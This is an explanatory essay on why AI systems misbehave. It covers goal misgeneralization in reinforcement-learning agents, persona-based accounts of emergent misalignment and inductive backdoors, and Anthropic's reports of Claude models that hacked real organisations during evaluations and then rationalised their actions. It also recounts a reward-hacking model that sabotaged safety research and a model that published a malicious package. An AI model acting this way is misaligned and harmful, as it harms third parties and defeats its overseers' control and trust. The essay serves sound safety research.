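An image reaches the network as separate red, green and blue channels, and a yellow line shows up in both red and green. The researchers' explanation is that each agent probably learned to detect the line mainly through one of these two channels. An agent that relies on the green channel can detect a green line but not a red one. An agent's choice between red and green lines accounted for 56 percent of the variation in how strongly it preferred the yellow gem to the red line, so reliance on one channel explains much of the behaviour but not all.

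Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tried to predict such preferences from an agent's training. They trained agents to reach an object of a given shape and colour, and in some cases a second object after it, then tested them on 276 pairs of objects. Shape usually mattered more than colour, the opposite of what Langosco and colleagues had seen. Preferences from the first stage of training persisted after the second.

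Their model gives each feature a value that rises in training when the feature belongs to the goal. Fitted to agents trained in one stage, the model also predicted the preferences of agents trained in two. But they had to estimate from the agents' behaviour how fast each feature gains value, so the training data alone would not have been enough to predict those preferences.

Swapping the two training stages could also significantly change the agents' final preferences when the two goal objects shared a feature. A reasoner who treated both stages as evidence about one fixed goal would reach the same conclusion in either order, so this departs from correct inference. The departure is probably small, since a version of the model that ignored order predicted the preferences almost as well.

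### A few levels that separate the goals

A level with the coin in the middle does distinguish the two hypotheses. Suppose the prior favours the right-hand end by 1,000 to 1, and the agent reaches the end of such a level without touching the coin and gets no reward. If the coin earns the reward, this outcome was certain. If the end earns it, suppose the outcome had only a 1 percent chance, perhaps because of a fault in the game. Each such level then favours the coin by 100 to 1.

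| Separating levels | Odds | Probability that the coin earns the reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 to 1 for the end | 0.1% |
| 1 | 10 to 1 for the end | 9% |
| 2 | 10 to 1 for the coin | 91% |
| 3 | 1,000 to 1 for the coin | 99.9% |

Three separating levels are enough, however many ordinary ones come between them. Reinforcement learning works differently because it raises the average reward, which depends on the share of separating levels rather than their number. If the coin is in a random place in 2 percent of levels, and an agent that always runs right hits it by accident in about half of those, the agent loses only about 1 percent of the available reward.

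Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues prove a general version of this point in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025). Training never produces a perfect agent, so developers must accept some shortfall in reward. If the share of levels that separate the intended goal from the wrong one is no larger than that shortfall, an agent that pursues the wrong goal everywhere can still count as successfully trained.

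Researchers used three small mazes to vary the share of training levels in which the intended goal and the wrong goal called for different behavior. In one, a mouse earned a reward for reaching cheese that was usually in the top left corner. With ordinary training, the mouse kept going to the corner until about 10 percent of the levels had the cheese elsewhere. The threshold was similar for a game with keys and chests, but only about 1 percent when the cheese usually lay on a dish and the wrong goal was to reach the dish. In a run of a million levels, 1 percent is 10,000 levels that distinguish the two goals. That was not enough in two of the mazes, though a correct reasoner would have identified the intended goal after seeing very few of them.

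Explaining the failure as sensible inference therefore works best when no training level separates the goals. If some levels do separate them, an agent that still pursues the wrong goal is underweighting that evidence. The keys are a similar case, because picking one up never earned a reward in training. An agent reasoning about what earned the reward could have ruled out keys. But training only required the agent to act in ways that earned reward, and collecting every key worked well while keys were scarce.

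The same researchers tested a way of choosing training levels based on the agent's regret, which is the difference between the highest reward it could have earned on a level and the reward it did earn. If the mouse always runs to the corner, its regret is zero when the cheese is there and high when the cheese is elsewhere. A second program looks for levels with high regret and uses them more often in training, so the mouse trains on more levels where the cheese is not in the corner.

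Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an agent trained almost perfectly to keep its highest regret low will come close to the best possible reward on any mix of the available levels. In the corner maze, all the regret-based methods they tested prevented the failure when 1 percent of the original levels separated the goals. The most advanced method worked in all three mazes even when the share was 1 in 100,000, but it relied on a separate calculation of the highest possible reward. When it had to estimate that reward from the agent's own past results, it did worse than ordinary training in the keys-and-chests game. The agent had rarely done well on the levels that separated the goals, so its regret there was underestimated.

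### Why doesn't the agent hedge?

A reasoner who cannot tell which of two goals is right should take both into account when acting. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 90 percent chance that reaching the right-hand end earns the 10 points and a 10 percent chance that collecting the coin does. A safe detour to the coin adds 1 point to its expected reward. In the CoinRun experiments, a reward lost 0.1 percent of its value for each step of delay, so a ten-step detour would reduce the expected reward by only about 0.09 points. That detour is worthwhile as long as the coin has more than about a 1 percent chance of being the goal.

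The trained agents did not hedge in this way. Armstrong and colleagues show one with the coin visible behind it, jumping against the right-hand wall. Every training level had ended at that point, so when this one continued, that was strong evidence that reaching the end was not the goal. Agents of this type have no memory, which limits how much they could learn from the delay, but they could also see a wall with no coin beside it, which never occurred in training.

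Armstrong and colleagues built an agent that does keep both possibilities open. Their algorithm compared the training levels with pictures from 50 new levels, without reward information for the new levels, and produced two hypotheses about what earned the reward. One version of the agent pursued both. For another version, a person chose which of two pictures showed the right goal.

| Agent | New levels in which it got the coin |
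|---|---|
| Always moves right | 55.5% |
| Ordinary training | 59.1% |
| Pursues both hypotheses | 65.4% |
| Pursues the hypothesis a person chose | 71.7% |

The comparison somewhat favours the new agents, because they had access to test levels before the final test. The algorithm is also proprietary, so others cannot easily check the result. Still, the result suggests that an agent can represent both goals and act on its uncertainty if it is designed to.

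In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested whether an ordinary CoinRun agent's uncertainty is useful by letting it hand control to an expert whenever it was unusually uncertain which action to take. The agent rarely asked for help when it came across a coin in the middle of a level, and mostly asked at the far wall, after it had already passed the coin. Asking for help at random moments worked better.

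Trinh and colleagues then trained a second program to decide when the agent needed help. When this program received the raw picture, it called the expert 11.4 percent of the time when the coin was visible and never when it wasn't. When it received only the agent's internal representation of the picture, the rates were 6.1 percent with the coin visible and 13.4 percent without it, and the program seemed to respond to ledges instead. They conclude that the agent probably does not represent the coin at all.

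If so, "overconfident" is not quite the right description. An overconfident reasoner considers two possibilities and gives one too much weight, but this agent seems to have had no way to consider the coin. In training, the coin gave it no information that the end wall did not already provide, so it had no need to learn to recognise one. Training statistics may explain this gap in what the agent learned to perceive, but the gap is not a conclusion the agent drew from evidence.

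The behavior of the agent with the misleading partner is harder to defend as sensible inference, because the penalties were among the agent's inputs. It may have had little practice in abandoning a partner, since its partners in training were always right. That makes the failure predictable, but a reasoner who knew what the penalties meant would have stopped following the partner.

### How common is it?

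Most of these environments were built to produce the failure, so they are weak evidence of how often it happens elsewhere. Shah and colleagues concede this about many of their own examples. They present two cases that nobody designed to produce the failure. One is the agent that followed its partner. The other is InstructGPT, an early OpenAI chatbot model that gave detailed advice on shoplifting. They suggest that InstructGPT had learned to be informative even when that was harmful, because its training contained few harmful questions. But OpenAI had told the people who rated its answers to put helpfulness first, so they may have rated such advice highly, which would make this a case of a wrongly specified reward.

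Langosco and colleagues reply that the conditions for goal misgeneralization are easy to meet. Training must be varied enough to produce robust skills, and some other goal must correlate with the intended one during training but not in use. They expect most real problems to meet both conditions. They acknowledge that meeting them does not guarantee misgeneralization, since an agent may still learn the intended goal.

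Counting the possible wrong goals is also not enough to tell how likely an agent is to learn one. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* criticises the argument that future AIs are likely to scheme against people because more goals are compatible with scheming than with good behaviour. The likelihood-ratio calculation gives one reason to be wary of such arguments. When two goals fit the data equally well, their relative odds depend on the prior, and a training process may strongly favour one goal over a thousand others that fit just as well.

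### Does the agent have a goal at all?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure objectively whether a system is pursuing a goal. In a maze without cheese, wandering at random is as good a way to find cheese as any other, so a mouse's behaviour there cannot show whether it wants some. If there is cheese and the mouse runs to it, its goal could be this piece, any piece, or relief from hunger. On their view, attributing a goal to a system shows only how well a particular formal model fits it. Examining the system's internal states does not solve the problem, because the researcher still has to distinguish one goal from a slightly more specific one.

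In CoinRun, the agent might have been heading right or heading for the end wall, so Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable to find out which. The agent went through it all 114 times it got there. But the part of the network that estimates future reward and guides training gave its highest estimates just before the wall. That part and the part that chooses actions had learned different substitutes for the coin from the same rewards, and it is unclear which substitute is the agent's goal.

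One reply is that a goal is worth attributing to an agent if it helps predict what the agent will do. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and assumed that the chance of choosing object A over object B depends only on the difference between their scores. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often in 89.7 percent of the remaining pairs. Training did not require the agents to have such consistent preferences between objects they had never seen together. This is enough for the inferential reading, which concerns which behaviour the training rewards support, not whether the network contains anything like a desire.

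Another reply is to combine behaviour with evidence from inside the model. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B, an open language model from OpenAI, navigate grids described in text. They could recover a rough map of the grid from the model's internal activity, including the positions of the model and the goal, and its moves were broadly consistent with that map. This is better evidence of a goal than behaviour alone, because it helps distinguish a model that is heading for the wrong place from one that is mistaken about where things are.

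The same model also pursued objects that only looked useful. When a grid contained a key but no door, it picked up the key in 17 percent of runs, and 75 percent of its inefficient moves took it toward the key. When two equally short routes led to the goal and one had a useless key on it, the model collected the key in 67 percent of runs. Keys usually open something in games and stories, so training on text gives a model some reason to treat them as useful. But the prompt explained what keys and doors did and showed the whole grid, which was enough to work out that this key was useless.

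## What do language models infer from training about who they are and where they are?

Before post-training, a language model has already learned to predict text by and about millions of people, whereas an agent trained in a maze starts with no knowledge of people. The model predicts what someone will write next more accurately if it can work out what that person is like. The writer's character is therefore a latent context, which a model might infer from its training examples much as it infers a text's language from the surrounding words.

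Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that this kind of inference explains much of how chatbots behave. In one of their examples, a woman asks a former colleague to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants, and he gives her a lukewarm reference. A base model can write such a story only if it keeps track of what the colleague wants. In this way, a language model learns from text to imitate characters, each with a set of traits. These characters are called personas.

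Developers can turn a base model into a rough assistant by formatting its input as a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant", which the model naturally continues with the Assistant's next reply. Post-training then adjusts those replies. According to the persona selection model, post-training mostly determines which character the Assistant is. Marks and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, do not claim to have originated this idea and trace it to several writers since 2022.

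### Training examples as evidence about a character

Pretraining gives the model a prior over personas. Each post-training example pairs an input x with a response y, and raises the weight of the personas that would have given that response:

p(persona|x,y) ∝ p(y|x,persona) · p(persona)

Suppose the Assistant starts out 98.9 percent likely to be honest and competent, 1 percent likely to be careless and 0.1 percent likely to be malicious. In each training example, the response adds a security hole to a program without telling the user. An honest and competent programmer would do this 0.1 percent of the time, a careless one 10 percent and a malicious one 50 percent.

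| Examples | Honest and competent | Careless | Malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.9% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| 2 | 0.3% | 28% | 71% |
| 5 | Almost 0% | 0.3% | 99.7% |

A malicious programmer is also likely to give malicious advice about other things. If the formula describes what finetuning does, training on bad code should change the model's answers to questions unrelated to code. But if the user asks for a security hole, perhaps to teach a class about them, all three programmers would supply one about equally often, so the weights should hardly change.

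After training, a model still has a distribution over personas, so a conversation can shift it further. Some users get harmful answers by filling a prompt with examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests. According to Marks and colleagues, this works because the examples are overwhelming evidence that the Assistant in this conversation complies with everything.

### Insecure code, old bird names and cheating

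Betley, Tan and colleagues tested something very close to this example in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They finetuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose responses contained security holes without mentioning them. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the finetuned model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 percent of the time, while the original model never did. In one answer Qureshi describes from this line of research, which Owain Evans leads, a model suggested that the user steal cargo from ships. In another, a model put Hitler's cabinet on the guest list for a dinner with historical figures.

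A control model trained on the same kind of insecure code, but in its training data the user asked for the code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class. This model showed almost none of the broader misbehaviour. Practice in writing bad code therefore can't explain the effect, since both models had it. Their training data differed in what the code implied about whoever wrote it.

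*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, which extends the work on GPT-4o, found the same effect in models that had never had safety training. This is evidence against another possible explanation, that finetuning simply weakens a model's safety training. The paper also found the effect in reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning.

The formula predicts the direction of the effect better than its size. In the table, five examples make the malicious persona almost certain. After 6,000, a reasoner with these probabilities would expect malice every time, but the finetuned model still answered most questions normally. Someone defending the formula could choose different probabilities, or reply that thousands of similar examples count for much less than thousands of independent ones. Either way, the experiment supports the claim that training moves the model toward certain personas,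 but not that it does so by the amount the formula implies. The coin-flip experiments gave a similar result for evidence in a prompt.

In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (December 2025), Betley and colleagues finetuned a model on harmless data that taught it to give outdated names for bird species. The model then answered other questions as if it were the 19th century. It named the telegraph as a major recent invention, and it could say that the United States had 38 states, which was true from 1876 to 1889. A general loss of accuracy would not explain why the errors all belong to the same period.

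Another of their datasets had 90 harmless biographical details that matched Hitler, such as a fondness for Wagner. No single detail identified him, but the finetuned model adopted his persona and became broadly misaligned. Weak clues can combine into strong evidence. If each detail were five times as likely for Hitler as for other people, and the details were independent, ten of them would multiply the odds that the person was Hitler by almost 10 million. Because none of these examples was bad, the result also counts against the idea that bad training examples just push a model along a general scale from good to bad.

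In a third experiment, the researchers trained a model to respond like the protective robot that Arnold Schwarzenegger plays in the second *Terminator* film. When they told the model that the year was 1984, the setting of the first film, it behaved like that film's murderous robot instead. The finetuning data contained no such behaviour, so the model must have drawn on what it had learned about the films in pretraining.

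These researchers chose their data to produce an effect, but developers can cause a similar one by accident. This can happen through reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored. In a November 2025 study, Anthropic found that a Claude model that learned to cheat on coding tasks also sabotaged safety research and expressed a desire for world domination. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a summary of the longer essay, explains that cheating suggests a subversive or malicious character, who would also sabotage research and want world domination. A habit of chasing high scores would not explain the sabotage, which earned the model nothing on the coding tasks. When the researchers explicitly asked the model to cheat during training, a technique called inoculation prompting, it no longer expressed a desire for world domination.

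The inference would be reasonable for ordinary text, since someone who slips security holes into other people's programs, or cheats whenever possible, probably has other bad traits. It misleads here because the examples do not come from such a person. Researchers assembled the insecure code on purpose, and faulty scoring rewarded the cheating.

In *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), OpenAI's researchers compared GPT-4o's internal activity before and after finetuning and found several features linked to misaligned personas. The most influential, a "toxic persona" feature, is also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text. The model misbehaved more when the researchers strengthened this feature and less when they weakened it, and they conclude that it controls emergent misalignment. These results are good evidence that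 finetuning reuses what the model had already learned about characters. Gibson and colleagues found that a much smaller network represents a probability for each training task, but OpenAI's results don't show that GPT-4o does the same for personas.

### Would the opposite result have fitted just as well?

One commenter on LessWrong objected that the persona essay could have explained the opposite results just as easily. Most insecure code comes from well-meaning programmers who know little about security. If GPT-4o had stayed harmless after the finetuning, the commenter argued, supporters of the persona account would have said that it had correctly inferred a careless author. Predictions made in advance would be much stronger evidence than explanations of known results.

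Marks replied that the training examples do not look like ordinary mistakes. Each response filled in a few missing lines of a program and included a security hole in them. He estimated that about a sixth of the examples gave every user of the computer full access to a file without being asked to. Another example, which he picked at random, handled patients' insurance details with a function whose documentation warns against using it on untrusted data.

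The commenter was not persuaded, arguing that hurried programmers do such things every day and vastly outnumber competent attackers, so even suspicious code is probably the work of someone careless. On that view, a model that stayed harmless 99 percent of the time would have confirmed the persona account. Marks answered that only the change matters, and that finetuning should make malicious behaviour more common than before, even if carelessness remains the more likely explanation.

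The earlier calculation supports Marks on this point. Suppose, as the commenter suggests, that careless and malicious programmers are equally likely to write the training examples. The examples then rule out the honest and competent persona but can't separate the other two, which stay at 10 to 1. The malicious persona still rises from 0.1 percent to 9 percent, because the most likely alternative has been ruled out. But if careless personas outnumber malicious ones by 1,000 to 1, the malicious persona's probability ends up at only 0.1 percent, which few tests would detect. So the account predicts that the malicious persona will become more likely, but how much more depends on figures that nobody has measured.

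The charge of hindsight is harder to answer. Marks said that he would not have counted a harmless model as strong evidence against the persona account, but he could still consistently count the effect as strong evidence for it. Suppose that the effect had a 30 percent chance under the persona account and a 3 percent chance under rival accounts. Finding the effect would then favour the persona account by 10 to 1, while not finding it would favour the rivals by only about 1.4 to 1. This argument works only if the effect was unlikely under the rival accounts. Marks recalled that he and many others had been sceptical of persona explanations until they saw this result, which suggests that it surprised them. But he offered no prediction recorded beforehand, so the commenter's complaint stands for the insecure-code experiment.

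The bird names are better evidence for Marks's account. Outdated names are more typical of people in the 19th century than of people today, so he would have struggled to claim success for the account if the model had kept answering as if it were in the present. The commenter suggested that some obscure online community might use old bird names for fun, but admitted that this was a stretch. The *Terminator* result, which neither of them discussed in this exchange, seems even more convincing, because the model did the opposite of what its finetuning examples showed in the one year when the films would lead us to expect that.

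### Is the character all there is?

Anthropic is confident that persona selection is an important part of how current assistants behave, but is unsure whether it is the whole explanation, since post-training might also give the system goals that do not belong to any character.

Marks and colleagues suggest that a system trained to keep users engaged might learn several personas and switch to another whenever the user seems bored. None of the personas would be trying to hold the user's attention, but the system as a whole would behave as if it were. Views differ on whether the network has aims of its own, apart from the character's. Some people imagine an alien agent that only pretends to be the Assistant, while the opposite extreme is that the network runs the character like a computer's operating system and has no aims of its own.

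One experiment by Marks and colleagues counts against the simplest version of the operating-system view. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which the user was about to flip a coin. Claude would get a harmless probability problem if the coin landed heads, but would have to help poison a city's water supply if it landed tails. The model had to continue the user's message, and a neutral predictor would have treated heads and tails as about equally likely. Claude continued with "heads" 88 percent of the time and "tails" 1 percent. Across 50 versions of the message, the base model typically gave each side about 50 percent. Post-training had therefore changed how the model predicts the user's words as well as the Assistant's. Marks and colleagues suggest that the Assistant's preferences may influence everything the model writes, but they do not consider the experiment conclusive.

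They also discuss errors that no human character would make, including strange answers to altered riddles. They argue that the network is simulating a competent assistant but lacks the ability to do it well, like an author who writes a brilliant chemist without knowing much chemistry. This is plausible, but it means that the persona account doesn't cover many of the errors that the inference view is meant to explain.

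The other doubt is whether the account will stay accurate. Models learn personas in pretraining, and developers scaled up post-training considerably during 2025. Marks and colleagues had not noticed the account becoming a worse guide to behaviour that year, but they think it could. *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* is more pessimistic. It accepts that the account explains emergent misalignment, but argues that it will not hold for superintelligent systems, because nothing in the training data resembles them and a prior over personas gives little guidance about a character nobody has described.

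### Mistaking the internet for a simulation

A model also has to infer what situation it is in. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations during tests of their hacking skills. Anthropic later found a fourth incident. The prompts had described the test environment as a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left the models connected.

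In September, after a longer investigation, Anthropic withdrew its first explanation, given in July, that the models attacked real targets because they believed these were part of the exercise. That would have been a clear case of sensible inference out of context, because exercises of this kind normally take place in simulations and the models were told in the prompt that this one did. In its report on the investigation, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, Anthropic said that it had relied too much on what the models wrote about their own beliefs, and that they had discounted considerable evidence that their surroundings were real.

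A strong prior that the environment is simulated can justify a lot of doubt that the internet is real. Suppose the odds start at 10,000 to 1 in favour of a simulation, and each independent clue favours the real internet by 2 to 1. After ten clues, the probability that the internet is real is only 9 percent. After 14 it is 62 percent, and after 20 it is 99 percent. In the run that worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. That run lasted almost 1,900 actions.

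The clues were not independent, because a perfect copy of the internet would explain all of them. Mythos 5 did describe its surroundings as a very elaborate simulation. But that explanation would fit any evidence, so its probability depends on its prior, and hardly anyone would build a copy of the internet for a hacking exercise.

Anthropic tested whether the models could recognise the evidence by showing separate copies of them the same observations, one at a time and without the rest of the run.

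| Model | Read as signs of a real system during the run | Read as signs of a real system when shown separately |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1% | 79% |
| Internal research model | 31% | 66% |

This comparison is less damning than it looks. The separate copies had not spent hours in what they had been told was a simulation, so they had less reason to doubt what they saw. The 1 percent figure also counts only explicit statements, and Mythos 5 did not address the question at all for 27 percent of its actions.

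Other results are much harder to explain by a strong prior. Anthropic stopped the Mythos 5 run at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after settling on its plan, the model acknowledged this possibility in up to 88 percent of its answers. By the 250th action, the figure had dropped to about 15 percent, although the model had kept seeing signs that the internet was real. When it did acknowledge some chance of harm, Anthropic asked why it was continuing. It backtracked in 56 percent of these cases, saying that everything was certainly simulated, and it stopped or did less in only 7 percent. In one exchange, it gave a 5 percent chance that its target was real, then lowered this to 1 or 2 percent when asked why it was proceeding, although the question contained no new evidence about the target.

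The model's beliefs also had little influence on its actions. At one point in the run, Anthropic edited the record to make it clearer that the internet was real. In 88 percent of replays, up from about 11 percent, the model then acknowledged that the internet might be real, but it took the next step toward its plan about 45 percent of the time with or without the edit. It abandoned its original route only when the record included an explicit statement that the system was live on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22 percent of replays. BayesBench had found the same gap between belief and action in a harmless setting, where models identified the type of film viewer but made poor use of that information.

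A reminder to stay within the scope of the task made Mythos 5 stop 90 percent of the time when it was the last thing in the record, but only 40 percent of the time when the model had taken three more turns since. Anthropic suspects a kind of momentum, in which the model carries on with whatever it has been doing. Inference may also play a part, since a model that treats its own earlier statements as reliable would take each "this is simulated" as further evidence for a simulation. But that wouldn't explain why an instruction about scope becomes less effective within three turns.

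The models in the other incidents behaved differently. The internal research model tested whether the internet was real, wrongly concluded that it was a replica, and stopped when it recognised the name of a real company. When Anthropic replayed that moment, the model backed off within ten turns only 5.5 percent of the time, so its restraint may have been luck. When questioned afterwards, it always conceded at least some bias in its reasoning. Claude Opus 4.7 correctly recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed that it was allowed to attack it because the company had the same name as the fictional target. It became much less likely to attack when Anthropic added clues that the attack was unauthorised. Attacking a real company without checking was reckless, but of all these errors, this one looks most like a sensible inference, because the model was misled by a real coincidence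 and responded to evidence against its conclusion.

Anthropic also searched its training data and found no single cause of the bias. Biased reasoning occurred during reinforcement learning but did not become more common as training went on, which suggests that the rewards did not directly encourage it. It has become less common in newer models, and more training aimed at good behaviour reduced it further.

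Anthropic also built a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 percent of runs, compared with about 30 percent for two later models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The later models took such actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. Since the surroundings were simulated, the test cannot show whether these models would recognise the real internet.

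## Are the errors systematic, and could the view be proved wrong?

When Anthropic replayed one moment of the Mythos 5 run many times, the model took the next step toward its plan in about 45 percent of the replays. Its training and the record it was given were the same each time, so they cannot explain why it went ahead in some replays and not others. If many errors vary this way, they may be noise rather than conclusions the model drew from its training.

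### Measuring inconsistency

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of a model's error is inconsistent. They divide the average error on a question into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the gap between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance is how widely its separate attempts scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is the share of the total error, summed over all the questions in a test, that comes from variance. A model that picks the same wrong option every time has an error-incoherence of 0, and a value near 1 means the model's errors follow almost no consistent pattern.

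The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 family. The tasks included difficult science questions, general knowledge questions, software repairs, and safety questions, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected. Each model attempted each question at least 30 times. On the two knowledge tests, it made three attempts with each of ten different sets of worked examples in the prompt.

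Errors were more incoherent on questions where the models reasoned longer or took more actions. Those questions also tend to be harder, so Hägele and colleagues compared attempts at the same question. Longer attempts were still much more incoherent than shorter ones, although they were right about as often. This result fits the noise explanation well, because random error should build up over a long task.

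Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions and slightly less consistent errors on the hardest ones, though theLATTER trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small transformers to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the transformers got larger, their bias fell much faster than their variance, which suggests that they learned to aim for the lowest point before they learned to reach it reliably.

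When o4-mini answered each science question 320 times, averaging its answers reduced the variance in inverse proportion to the number averaged, as statistical theory predicts, while the bias stayed the same. A larger reasoning budget slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4.

### Criticism of the study

Hägele and colleagues concluded that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the determined pursuit of a wrong goal. The LessWrong post *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* objects that error-incoherence, the share of a model's error that comes from variance, has little to do with what people normally mean by incoherence. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 counts as extremely incoherent even though it almost never errs, because nearly all of its error is variance. A broken model that always gives the same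 answer counts as perfectly coherent. The post also argues that the paper's abstract stressed the cases where larger models were less coherent, although the results were mixed.

One of the researchers agreed that the word "coherence" had confused readers and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. The researcher also accepted that some of the writing had overstated what the results imply for superintelligent systems. In the revised blog post, Hägele and colleagues describe the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as inconsistent, and call the effect of long tasks their most robust finding.

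*another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* questions that finding. It suggests that a short argument may be able to support only one or two of the options in a question, while a longer one can make a plausible case for more of them. The questions would then cause longer attempts to end in more varied answers, whichever model was answering. Comparing attempts at the same question does not rule this out.

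Another commenter pointed out that acting at random is sometimes the best strategy. A perfect rock-paper-scissors player varies its moves unpredictably, so it would look inconsistent from one game to the next. Similarly, a model that makes sensible inferences could give inconsistent answers.

### One belief, several answers

Suppose a model gives option A a 40 percent chance of being right, B 35 percent and C 25 percent, and its training data justify these figures. If a program picks the model's answer at random in those proportions, the model will give all three answers over many attempts, even though these probabilities never change.

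One version of the decomposition treats each answer as a list of probabilities, so that choosing B is (0, 1, 0), and adds up the squared differences. If A is correct, then

bias² = (1 − 0.40)² + 0.35² + 0.25² = 0.545

variance = 1 − (0.40² + 0.35² + 0.25²) = 0.655

and the error-incoherence is 0.655/1.2, or 55 percent. More than half of the error is variance, even though the model has one stable belief.

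Now take a second model, whose reasoning wanders. It ends up certain of A in 40 percent of its attempts, certain of B in 35 percent and certain of C in 25 percent. Its answers look exactly like the first model's, and averaging them gives the same result. The two models differ only when someone asks how probable each option is:

| | Answers over many attempts | Stated probabilities | Error-incoherence of answers | Error-incoherence of stated probabilities |
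|---|---|---|---|---|
| One stable belief | 40% A, 35% B, 25% C | 40/35/25 every time | 55% | 0% |
| A new conviction each time | 40% A, 35% B, 25% C | 100% for A, B or C | 55% | 55% |

The inference view can even predict high variance, as when DeepSeek-V3 gave different dates for Adam Kalai's birthday. A consistent error doesn't confirm the view, because inductive bias can also make an agent go to the same wrong corner in every maze.

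### Separating a divided belief from noise

For the main knowledge-test results, Hägele and colleagues asked the commercial models for the probability of each option. Repeated sampling from one fixed belief therefore cannot account for the variance in those answers. They report this format only for the commercial models, so such sampling could still explain some of the variance in Qwen3's answers.

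Some of the variance may come from the changing examples in the prompt and the rest from the reasoning. Because the models made three attempts with each set of examples, comparing the variation within sets to the variation between sets can separate the two. Neither source would fit very well with the models weighing evidence correctly. Worked examples about other questions contain little evidence about this one, so changing them should not change the answer much. Further thought can legitimately change an answer, as a calculation does, but if two attempts at the same prompt end up 90 percent sure of different options, at least one of them has gone wrong.

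Comparing stated probabilities with the frequencies of sampled answers also helps, but a mismatch is not always a sign of noise. Wagner and Abend (2025) explain in *What do Language Model Probabilities Represent?* that even an ideal model should produce different probabilities for different purposes. Suppose a coin lands heads 60 percent of the time. When the model continues a sentence, it should write "heads" as often as people do. When it predicts a flip, it should always say "heads", and it should answer 60 percent only when someone asks for the probability.

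A model that states probabilities of 40, 35 and 25 percent for options A, B and C but always chooses A may be answering sensibly, since A is the most likely option. A model that states a 95 percent probability for A but chooses it in only 40 percent of attempts is harder to explain. Comparing stated probabilities with choices must also allow for temperature, a setting that controls how randomly each token is chosen. At 0.6, the value used for Qwen3, probabilities of 40, 35 and 25 percent for the final letter become about 44, 35 and 20 percent.

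A model's stated probabilities can be a better guide to what it has learned than its sampled responses. *BehaviorBench* (2026) compared these two ways of predicting how a human population would respond to nine tasks. Most general-purpose models were more accurate when they described the whole distribution than when researchers sampled individual responses from them. Models trained specifically to imitate human behaviour tended to do better when sampled. One of them, Centaur-70B, ranked second when sampled and last when it described the distribution. Researchers should use both methods, because neither gives direct access to a model's belief. The martingale test, which many models failed on long runs, also checks whether a model's predictions are consistent with one another.

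On long tasks, a model may also lose track of information it had at the start. *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* proposes testing for this by repeating the key information just before the model acts. If the error disappears, the model had the right information and values but had stopped using the information. The post offers no data, but Anthropic's reminder to Mythos 5 was a similar test, and the reminder worked far better when it was the last thing in the record. A prior does not explain why such failures are inconsistent.

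### Can a prior explain anything?

Even a perfectly consistent error leaves a problem for the inference view, because someone can usually invent a prior that makes the error look reasonable. If an altered riddle's wording favours the altered reading by 50 to 1 and a model still gives the standard answer in 70 percent of attempts, prior odds of about 117 to 1 in favour of the standard version would explain it. If the model gives the standard answer in 20 percent of attempts, prior odds of 12.5 to 1 would explain that too. For any rate between 0 and 100 percent, some prior fits, so a good fit is no evidence for the explanation.

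Psychologists have had this argument about people. Jones and Love (2011), in *Bayesian Fundamentalism or Enlightenment?*, complained that many Bayesian models of the mind ignored its mechanisms and explained behaviour through the environment, which the researchers seldom measured. Bowers and Davis (2012), in *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience*, directly criticised Bayesian theorists for explaining behaviour after the fact, since a theorist can adjust the prior, the likelihood and the assumed penalties for errors until the model matches what people did. They added that Bayesian researchers rarely checked whether a simpler, non-Bayesian account would have predicted the same behaviour.

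Griffiths, Chater and colleagues replied in *How the Bayesians Got Their Beliefs (and What Those Beliefs Actually Are)* (2012). They distinguished the Bayesian framework from the models researchers build with it. The framework is a language for stating theories, and researchers should judge it by whether it leads to good ones. Each model makes specific assumptions, which experiments can show to be wrong. Griffiths and colleagues also denied that Bayesian researchers generally believe people reason optimally.

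This is a good defence of Bayesian psychology, but it gives less support to the claim that a model's failures are sensible. That claim is about particular errors, and a framework that could describe any error cannot show that these ones are reasonable. Its defender has to commit to a specific prior and treat wrong predictions as evidence against the claim.

A real test therefore needs a prior measured from the training data, not estimated from the errors it is supposed to explain. The prediction must also be fixed before anyone sees the results, and a rival explanation must predict something different. The lack of a recorded prediction was central to the persona dispute. *Embers of Autoregression* derived its predictions from the training task rather than from a particular error, but McCoy and colleagues had no access to GPT-4's training data.

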